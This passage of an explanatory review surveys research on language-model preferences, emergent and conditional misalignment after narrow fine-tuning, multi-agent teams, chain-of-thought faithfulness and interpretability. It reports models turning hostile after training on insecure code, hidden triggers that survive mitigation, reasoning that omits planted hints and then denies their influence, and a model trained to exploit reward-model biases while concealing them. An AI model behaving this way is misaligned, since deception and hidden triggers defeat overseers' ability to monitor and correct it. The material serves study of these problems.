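The two findings mostly concern different things, since Sun and colleagues ranked models against one another, whereas Trhlik and colleagues ranked outcomes within each model. If every model becomes bolder by the same amount in a new task, their order stays the same even though each one behaves differently. The shared lean towards the Global South in video scripts is a shift of this kind. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports a similar pattern for moral dilemmas in Korean and English. The exact scores changed, but Claude Opus committed itself less strongly than Claude Haiku in both languages. A buyer can therefore rely more on a finding that one model is more cautious than another than on a measurement of the exact point at which either will act.

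Smolin and Wilder's cases also have right answers, and many of their prompts state the rule for deciding. A question such as which country has cooler people has neither. But context still changed the choices in 31 per cent of the comparisons on measurable traits, against 40 per cent on subjective ones, so choices with a right answer are only somewhat more stable. Smolin and Wilder didn't put their patients into a news article or a Reddit post, so their results can't show whether beliefs would stay the same there.

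Researchers disagree more directly about whether preferences are coherent even within one setting. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. If a model's preferences are coherent, improving an outcome should never make the model choose it less often. The table shows how often all seven versions passed this test for three sizes of GPT-5.4.

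| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest was less coherent than the middle one, which counts against the claim that coherence grows with scale. The test is strict, though, because a sequence fails if even one of its six steps dips slightly. If each step had an independent 90 per cent chance of going the right way, only 53 per cent of sequences would pass. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models start work on the tasks the models chose, and reported in *AI Revealed Preferences* that cycles became rarer as capability rose. The effect of scale seems to depend on which kind of coherence one measures.

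A model might also contain several coherent rankings. Suppose it picks one of three at random for each choice: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. It will choose A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. Each ranking is consistent, but the combined preferences are circular. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found that such mixtures often predicted the choices of seven open models better than one noisy ranking did. If the deployment context changes which ranking a model is likely to use, this would also explain the results of Trhlik and colleagues, but that is a conjecture because Chawla and colleagues did not vary the context in this way.

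Even very coherent choices may have little to do with a model's other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings to some of seven models' choices, and the rankings correctly predicted 94 per cent of the rest. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know about the promise favoured the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8 per cent of the time. Similarly, *STONIC* (2026) found that a model's ratings of individual values predicted its choices between conflicting values in only 10 of 35 configurations.

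### Training on one narrow task

Organisations often fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples, and this can change its behaviour far beyond the subject of those examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. When they then asked it questions unrelated to code, it gave harmful or hostile answers 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers. For the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent.

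Training on secure code had no such effect, and apparently neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues concluded that the model had learned from the apparent intent behind the examples as well as their content. It is less certain why training should produce such a broad change. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Soligo and colleagues suggest that a broad change is easier to learn in training than a narrow one.

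Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Conditional misalignment*, that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching examples did misbehave when a question contained cues from the training prompts. They also found that methods meant to prevent the problem often hid it. After training on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful answers, GPT-4o gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of standard test questions. When a system prompt told it to write its answers as Python code, the rate was 22.3 per cent. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not reliably remove the effect.

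Cues that seem harmless can trigger bad answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no bad answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were bad when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Few companies would train a model on poisonous recipes, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary fine-tuning. But the experiment shows that a model can do well on general questions and still have a fault that appears only when a prompt resembles its training data.

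### Working in a team

Even with the same weights, a model can also behave differently when it works alongside copies of itself. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents (models that act through tools) with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which the instructions described as fatal if missed.

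The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget for the 100 test patients allowed only 14 treatments. Because 28 of the patients had sepsis, the agents had to decide how many cases to miss.

When Claude Mythos Preview worked in teams, the programs it built caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than when it worked alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models lost between 12 and 17. Neither a team's behaviour on one task nor the model's behaviour when working alone was therefore a good guide to the team's behaviour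 on the other task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer kept to its own part, so teams less often tested the whole program, noticed that it was missing patients or tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on average, and controlling for those three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points. The language model used to identify the behaviours in the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its results, although it had to quote evidence. On the recommender task, the same explanation held consistently only for Opus 4.7.

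Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and give one programmer the authority to change anyone's code to meet them. On the sepsis task, this brought teams of all five models back to roughly the level of a single agent.

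## Do a model's own explanations show why it answered as it did?

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and in its reasoning it said it chose the show for its popularity. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs. The show was just as popular at the bottom, so popularity can't have been the main reason.

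Asking a model for its reasons takes almost no effort and needs no access to its internals, so this is the kind of explanation most users get.

### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

A model writes a post-hoc explanation after its answer, usually because a user has asked for it. It writes a chain of thought before its answer, so that reasoning is part of its input when it writes the answer.

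An explanation written after the answer can't have caused it. The model generates the explanation as it does any other text, by predicting likely next tokens, this time from the question, the answer and a request for reasons. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer. This is probably too strong, because a model can reuse some of the activations it computed for the earlier text. But the explanation may not depend on those activations, and a reason that merely sounds right will usually satisfy the user.

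A model's chain of thought can affect its answer. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave five models the same chain of thought for medical calculations, after removing any explicit statement of the answer. Agreement between the models rose from 25 to 66 per cent, and they sometimes agreed on a wrong answer.

A model's written reasoning can affect its answer and still omit what influenced that reasoning. Suppose an applicant's name makes a model look harder for faults in a CV. The chain of thought will list the faults that lead to a rejection, but it may never mention the name. Some influences also seem to act before the reasoning starts. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which classifiers used a model's activations from before it began writing its reasoning to predict whether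 it would use a hint. Their predictions were as good as those of a language model that read the whole chain of thought.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) call the first property causal faithfulness, meaning that the answer depends on the written reasoning. They call the second explanatory faithfulness, meaning that the reasoning reflects how the model made its decision. Most of the experiments below concern explanatory faithfulness.

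### The hint experiment

Researchers can't look up the true cause of an answer, so they plant one:

1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B.
3. They check whether the answer has moved to B.
4. They check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

A single changed answer may be due to chance, so careful versions of the test repeat the first two steps. Karvonen and colleagues asked each question ten times with the hint and ten times without, and counted the hint as influential only if it raised the share of answers that matched it by at least 50 percentage points.

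A faithful explanation mentions the hint when it changed the answer and doesn't cite it as a reason when it made no difference. Suppose 100 trials turn out like this:

| | Hint mentioned | Hint not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Answer moved | 8 | 12 |
| Answer did not move | 2 | 78 |

The simplest measure uses only the top row, where the model mentioned 8 of 20 influential hints, or 40 per cent. A model could score 100 per cent on this by mentioning every hint, whether or not it mattered. Cheah and colleagues therefore use the correlation between influence and mention across all four cells:

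φ = (8 × 78 − 12 × 2) / √(20 × 80 × 10 × 90) = 0.5

A value of 1 means that the model mentions exactly the hints that changed its answers, and 0 means that its mentions give no information about which hints did.

### What models leave out

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. They added text suggesting a particular answer, which shifted the models' answers, but the models' reasoning never mentioned it, according to Mehta's *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026). In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues gave hints to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* reports that these models also rarely mentioned the hints that had influenced them.

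Mehta's study tested 11 models available in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on multiple-choice questions with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints were tags marking an answer as verified, and others were remarks that a user who is usually right believed the answer was correct. When simply told to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 394 of 1,908 trials, or 20.7 per cent. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes 99.4 per cent of the time. Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them.

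The figures don't support so strong a conclusion. The 20.7 per cent counts every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint and had no influence to report. A more useful figure is how often a model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. By Mehta's counts, this happened in 382 (10 per cent) of the 3,819 trials in which the prompt didn't tell the model to look for hints. Half of those 3,819 trials warned the model that someone was monitoring its reasoning, which made no significant difference. Some of the 382 may have been ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint.

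The 99.4 per cent is also doubtful, because asking a model whether it noticed any hints encourages it to say yes. When Mehta told models to check for hints in questions that contained none, they appeared to report one in 68.2 per cent of 220 trials. The 68.2 per cent is uncertain too, because the program that detected mentions searched for words such as "hint" and would have counted a statement that there was no hint.

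Follow-up questions may also reveal little about whether a hint influenced the answer. Mehta classes the follow-up responses in 317 of the 382 cases as denials. Unless the counts contain an error, the models in most of these cases must have acknowledged seeing the hint but denied that it affected them.

In one of Mehta's smaller experiments, telling models to report hints raised the share of trials in which they mentioned one from 51.4 to 86.4 per cent, but accuracy fell from 43.6 to 27.7 per cent. The models also chose the hinted wrong answer more often, with the share of trials rising from 29.5 to 53.2 per cent. The trials didn't use matched questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

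### Hints that arrive through tools

Deployed systems rarely receive anything as crude as a tag marked "verified". In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) instead gave models evidence about a user's leanings. One scenario was a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, with signs that the user was liberal or conservative. The evidence appeared in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the user's preference.

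The researchers then checked whether the reasoning behind answers that matched the preference included a decision to suit the user. In all 15 open models, it did so less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in the message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. It also did so less often when the model had to infer the preference.

A model that seldom follows preferences has little to conceal, so Gema and colleagues also calculated how often an answer matched the preference with no record of the decision:

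unrecorded share = F × (1 − R)

F is the share of answers that match the preference, and R is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision. The unrecorded share is F × (1 − R). If half the answers match and the reasoning records the decision in 60 per cent of those, the unrecorded share is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent of all answers. In every model, the unrecorded share was higher for tools than for messages, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

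Some answers would have matched the user's side anyway, so explanations of them need not mention the preference. If tool results influence models less, these coincidental matches make up a larger share of all matches and lower R even when the explanations omit nothing. This could account for part of the gap, though probably not the largest differences.

Telling models to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven models where it narrowed, this was mainly because the reasoning became less complete about preferences in the user's message. Many deployed systems depend on retrieved documents, memory and tools, so a chain of thought may be least complete about the parts of the deployment context that users can't see.

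### Influences that nobody planted

Planting a hint can show that a model leaves a cause out of its explanation, but not which causes it leaves out in ordinary work. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such omitted causes in three tasks: choosing job candidates to interview, approving loans and admitting students. A language model read 30 applications for each task and proposed factors that might affect the decision. It then wrote two versions of each application that differed in one factor, and seven models judged both versions.

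The researchers counted the pairs in which the decision changed. Random changes should favour each version about equally often, so a clear imbalance indicates that the factor has an effect. If there was a clear imbalance and the model cited the factor as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of the changed pairs, they called the factor an unverbalised bias. "Bias" here means a systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair.

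Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one of two loan applications and approved the other, though they differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It cited the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejection, but reasoned that good credit outweighed the same ratio in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the changed pairs.

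In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured names associated with Black candidates, usually without citing either factor. Both Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. Most effects were between 2 and 6 points.

Grok 4.1 Fast had few unverbalised biases, partly because it often mentioned applicants' demographics. Of 30 factors that counted as unverbalised biases in the other six models, 10 did not count for Grok because it cited them, and 17 because their effect was not statistically significant. The method counts a factor as cited even when the model dismisses it, for instance by calling someone's heritage irrelevant to a loan, so a short list of unverbalised biases doesn't mean a model ignores race or gender.

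The weaker findings should be treated with caution. A third of the reported effects have 95 per cent confidence intervals that include zero. A rewritten application can also differ in more than the intended factor. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42 per cent of the proposed factors for this reason, but some flawed ones may have remained.

### Evidence that explanations help

A model's explanation may be useful for understanding its behaviour even if it omits some causes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this. It tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made yes-or-no judgements about short descriptions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave, and explained each judgement. The tests also included moral dilemmas.

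The test has two phases, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes for a similar experiment. A second model, the predictor, first sees a question, the original model's answer and a related question, and predicts how the original model will answer the related one. It then sees the original model's explanation too and predicts again. In Mayne and colleagues' version, the two questions came from real datasets and differed in at most two details, such as a patient's age.

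The precision score of Chen, Zhong and colleagues, described earlier, has no such first phase, so it can't separate what the explanation adds from what the predictor could have guessed. Mayne and colleagues measure the difference. Because there is less room for improvement when the first predictions are already good, they divide it by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

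A_with and A_without are the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent, errors fall from 30 to 20 in every 100 predictions. The gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or one third, which is the share of errors the explanations remove. A rise from 94 to 96 per cent would also remove a third.

Averaged over five predictors, the normalised gain was positive for every model and ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 points. The normalised gain varied widely between subjects, from 6.0 per cent on moral dilemmas to 42.8 per cent on diabetes. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, which used people as well as models as predictors, also found positive results, according to Mayne and colleagues.

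A model's explanations can help predict its behaviour even if they do not reflect self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations improved prediction more in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with its own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the replacements, so the replacements provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. The remaining difference is some evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack.

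Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on the same data to predict how changes to a prompt would affect the behaviour of one of them. That model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did.

### Why unusual behaviour is harder to explain

Karvonen and colleagues also got a less favourable result for explanations in general. They had another model search for unexpected behaviour, mostly in answers to prompts from real chatbot users, and then changed the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 runs because two quantities were named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30 runs.

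Five predictors judged whether particular changes to a prompt would alter the behaviour of two Qwen models. The Qwen models' explanations didn't improve the predictions of any of the five.

The most likely reason for the difference is the choice of cases. Mayne and colleagues used fairly routine judgements, where a sensible reason, such as the patient's age, is often the real one. Karvonen and colleagues chose behaviour because it was odd, and a sensible-sounding reason is a poor guide to odd behaviour. If so, a model's explanations help least with odd answers, which are the ones people most want explained.

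### Do the tests suit language models?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit language models. Many of these tests change the input and observe the output, and they rely on assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. One is that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way. Another is that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs is reasoning similarly. Both are doubtful when chance or a missing comma can change an answer. The tests also assume that each part of the input contributes independently and that some parts matter more than others, but a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training.

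Chance and prompt sensitivity are good reasons to use better controls. If a harmless rewording changes 10 per cent of answers and a hint changes 25 per cent, up to 10 of those 25 points may have nothing to do with the hint's content. Researchers can measure this background variation with repeated runs and neutral rewordings. The possibility that a model ignores its input is a weaker defence of its explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues recognise that if a model attributes its answer to a word but gives the same answer without it, the explanation may well be wrong.

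They would prefer people to treat a model's explanation as an argument to check, not as a record of how the model reached its answer. A doctor could assess a model's case for a diagnosis by checking the evidence it cites, whatever led the model to that diagnosis. This works when the reader has the evidence and the expertise to judge it. It doesn't help someone who wants to know whether their name affected a model's decision about them.

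*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether models' reports about their own state stay the same when only the wording around them changes. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to submit data to a program that rejected every attempt. With each action, they rated their own strain from 1 to 7. One of their tools was described as clearing strain and restoring a neutral state, but it had no effect on the task.

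After the models used this tool, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although none of the 200 runs in the study succeeded. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect. The soothing description lowered the ratings even when the tool's reply was neutral. Two of the four models still showed the effect when instructed to ignore such language and rate only progress on the task.

The ratings were therefore poor evidence about progress. It is less clear that they were unfaithful. Szeider accepts that the soothing words may have changed something inside the models and that the ratings may have reflected this change. The experiment also concerns models' reports of a state, not their reasons for an answer, so it supports the hint experiments only indirectly.

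### Training models to give the real reason

Cheah and colleagues tried to correct this fault by training two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They inserted words into questions and rewarded a model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation if it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it had not. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report. If inserting "secretly" changes the model's answer about Jordan's motive from being helpful to taking credit, a faithful explanation should mention that word.

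The correlation between whether an insertion influenced the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on questions not used in training. If half the insertions had mattered and both kinds of error were equally common, a correlation of 0.664 would mean that explanations were right about whether the insertion mattered 83 per cent of the time.

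The researchers had first trained the models only to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer. The predictions became about as accurate, but the models still failed to mention the influential words in their explanations, so being able to identify an influence evidently doesn't lead a model to disclose it.

The improvement carried over poorly to other kinds of influence. After training on random insertions, Llama became somewhat better at disclosing the effect of a user's opinion, but Qwen did not. Training on users' opinions didn't make either model better at disclosing the effect of random insertions.

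Karvonen and colleagues took a broader approach, training two Qwen models on tens of thousands of questions about whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. The models' yes-or-no predictions improved, even on planted hints, which the training had not included. When the researchers instead trained the models to write full explanations, the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. They helped weak predictors but misled strong ones.

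Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should make consistency between a model's behaviour and its descriptions of it a general goal of training. So far, training has achieved this most clearly for the kinds of influence on a model's behaviour that researchers chose in advance.

### Useful on average, wrong in a particular case

Explanations that raise a predictor's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent help on average, but they may have corrected 15 predictions in every 100 and made 5 correct ones wrong. Someone with a single explanation can't tell whether it helped or misled the predictor.

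Mayne and colleagues found that between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the related question wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that, with equal numbers at risk, it would not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Some misleading cases may reflect only random variation, since each model answered each question just once.

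The same problem arises with the loan applicants. Claude Sonnet 4's approval rates differed by only 3.7 percentage points between religions, so applicants' finances probably decided most cases. An explanation that cites debt would then be right for most rejected applicants and wrong for a few, but it could read the same for all of them.

A lender can test whether a factor affects the model's decision in a particular case by changing only that factor and running both versions of the application many times. If the model approves the original in 40 runs out of 100 and the altered version in 70, the factor affects the decision in that case, whether or not the model's explanation mentions it. An applicant who has only the explanation can't run this test.

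## What can be learned from a model's internals and from tracing its inputs?

Researchers can trace a model's output back to parts of its input, or they can study the activations the model computes while producing it. Both approaches can reveal causes that the model's own explanation leaves out, but the results of either may seem to show more than they do.

### Sharing out credit among the words

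Input attribution gives each part of an input a number for its contribution to the output. The best-known version, the Shapley value, comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Suppose a model reads the two-word review "not good" and estimates the probability that the review is positive. Running it on every combination of the words gives four results:

| Words the model receives | Probability that the review is positive |
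|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| "good" | 0.8 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "not good" | 0.1 |

A word's Shapley value is the average change in probability from adding that word, taken over every order in which the words could be added. Adding "not" first lowers the probability by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.4. Adding it second lowers the probability by 0.7, from 0.8 to 0.1, so its value is −0.4. Adding "good" first raises the probability by 0.3, and adding it second lowers the probability by 0.3, so its value is 0. The two values add up to −0.4, the total change from 0.5 to 0.1.

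The word "good" has a large effect in both orders, but the two effects happen to cancel, so its value is 0. Deleting it from the review would still raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.4.

The number of combinations doubles with each extra word and passes a million at 20 words, so programs such as SHAP estimate the values from a sample of them. They also have to replace the missing words with something, and SHAP usually averages over examples from the training data, which serve as a baseline. Another popular method, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a single baseline, such as an all-black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between them.

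### Why attributions don't predict the response to a change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a whole family of methods has this kind of problem. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model just adds together a separate function of each input, each input gets the value it would get if its function were the whole model.

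Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both, and people often cite these properties as reasons to trust them.

The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the input in question must be able to vary over a range, and some of the baseline must lie outside the small neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the family of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

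Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower their chance of approval. Specificity is the probability of correctly answering "raise", and sensitivity is the probability of correctly answering "lower", each measured on the least favourable model. For anyone who relies only on the attribution,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, which is just as good.

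The proof is easiest to follow when income is the only input, because completeness then fixes its attribution as the output minus the baseline average. If two models both give this applicant a 0.7 chance of approval and both average 0.5 over the baseline, income gets an attribution of 0.2 in each. Near the applicant's income, the chance of approval can still rise with income in one model and fall in the other, since their outputs for people with very different incomes can keep both averages at 0.5. The attributions are identical, so they can't be used to tell the models apart.

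This result concerns the worst case, and attributions might work better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested neural networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They checked whether attributions could identify which way the output would move when a feature changed, and which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance on both tasks. Simpler methods, such as taking the gradient at the input itself, sometimes did better on tables, but every method was near chance on images.

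None of these networks was a language model, and the proof assumes inputs that vary continuously, whereas a word is either present or absent. But the "not good" example shows that attributions can mislead in the same way with words. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers made this mistake, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

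They propose instead to state the question exactly and run the model many times on changed inputs, as in the lender's test of paired applications. An attribution may still be a quick way to choose which words to change first.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Researchers collect texts with and without the property, record the activations h at one layer, and fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

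P(property) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

gives high values for texts with the property and low values for the rest. The output for a new text is a probability, for instance that a question is unanswerable.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. Sclar and colleagues' classifier could identify a prompt's layout, but that didn't show that the layout had changed any particular answer.

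A probe can even succeed on an untrained network. In 2009 neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probes, input attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The reason is fairly clear for probes, since a random network still turns different words into different numbers, which a classifier can often separate. Researchers should therefore train the same probe on an untrained copy of the model. If the probe does as well there, its accuracy is not evidence of anything the model learned.

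### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A probe can find only a property that someone thought to look for. Other properties are hard to find by examining the model's neurons, the individual units that process information in each layer, because a neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

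A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It converts the activations h into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. If ĥ is the rebuilt version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

A higher λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. The output is a short list of active features with their strengths, and researchers label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Barberá and Popa-Fabre describe a feature in a Claude model that is active on mentions of Margaret Thatcher, including mentions of her age when she died.

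A transcoder learns to predict the output of a block of neurons, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders on a small 18-layer model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Model | Features in the transcoder | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
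| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Even with 30 million features, the reconstruction missed about a fifth of what the neurons in Haiku did. The researchers call this remainder "dark matter".

The labels researchers give to features can be wrong. For simple addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check a feature against every possible addition problem, and they found many mistakes in the labels they had chosen by reading examples. They had labelled one feature as responding to sums ending in 5, but it responded only when a number ending in 6 was added to one ending in 9. Nobody can check a feature for refusing harmful requests against every possible input. Features can also be narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Haiku completed twelve prompts with the word "during", yet no feature was active on all twelve.

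A good label should at least hold for new kinds of text, and the evidence on this favours ordinary probes over sparse autoencoders. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for autoencoder features that identify whether a question is answerable. On data like the training data, the best features reached an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for probes. On unfamiliar data the results varied widely, and only a few of the top features matched the probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested probes on eight datasets that differed from the training data, for instance because the text was in another language or named cartoon characters instead of historical figures. Probes trained directly on activations did better than probes that used autoencoder features. Autoencoders seem more useful for suggesting properties to look for than for detecting one that researchers have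 already chosen.

### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't explain how they produced an answer. An attribution graph is a diagram of the influences between features on one prompt, from the input tokens to the output token. Ameisen and colleagues build it in five steps:

1. They replace the model's neurons with transcoder features, which gives a "replacement model".
2. They run one prompt and add correction terms, called error nodes, so that the replacement's output matches the original's exactly.
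3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the weight of the connection.
4. They remove the parts that matter least. This usually cuts the number of features and other nodes tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by about 20 per cent.
5. They group similar features by hand and name the groups.

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied this method to Haiku. When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph had a two-step path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

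The graphs capture only part of the model's computation. Without error nodes, the replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on only 50 per cent of test prompts, which excluded easy cases where the original was more than 80 per cent confident. With error nodes included, features accounted for about 80 per cent of the inputs to the important parts of an average graph before trimming. Lindsey and colleagues reported "satisfying insight" from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This was their own judgement rather than a score against a fixed standard, and the cases they published came from that quarter.

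The failures have identifiable causes. The method treats the model's attention as given. Attention moves information from one token to another, so the method can't explain why the model moved a particular piece of information. For example, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, but the graph connected the answer to the letter B and not to anything about the date. In another case, Haiku refused a request, written in jumbled capitals, for password-stealing software. Almost everything on the jumbled words was an error node, so the refusal couldn't be traced to its source. The graphs also omit inactive features, even though a model may invent an answer because its "can't answer" features were switched off.

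Reading a graph also takes skilled labour. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) finds the results strikingly descriptive but notes that they need a lot of manual labelling and grouping. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated both steps with a program that groups features by their effects and has a language model write and score the descriptions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the program found groups of features responsible for a jailbreak that makes the model give harmful advice.

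### Removing and amplifying features

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model and observing the output. If changing the supposed cause doesn't affect the output, or if a random change of the same size affects it just as much, the hypothesis is doubtful.

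Lindsey and colleagues tested the Dallas graph by changing features inside Haiku, and the results matched the graph. Suppressing the Dallas features led Haiku to output other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the output was "Sacramento".

They also studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One supposed bias was to give poems higher scores if they had an extra verse about the poem itself. Training had also penalised the model for mentioning these biases, so asking for its reasons was unlikely to help. Suppressing the features related to the biases cut the probability of starting the extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. On a question about law schools, it cut the share of answers that went on to recommend calling the emergency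 services from 42 to 6 per cent, and the share that went on to recommend voting from 56 to 0 per cent. These results are strong evidence that the features helped cause the behaviour, and that the model had learned to conceal this cause.

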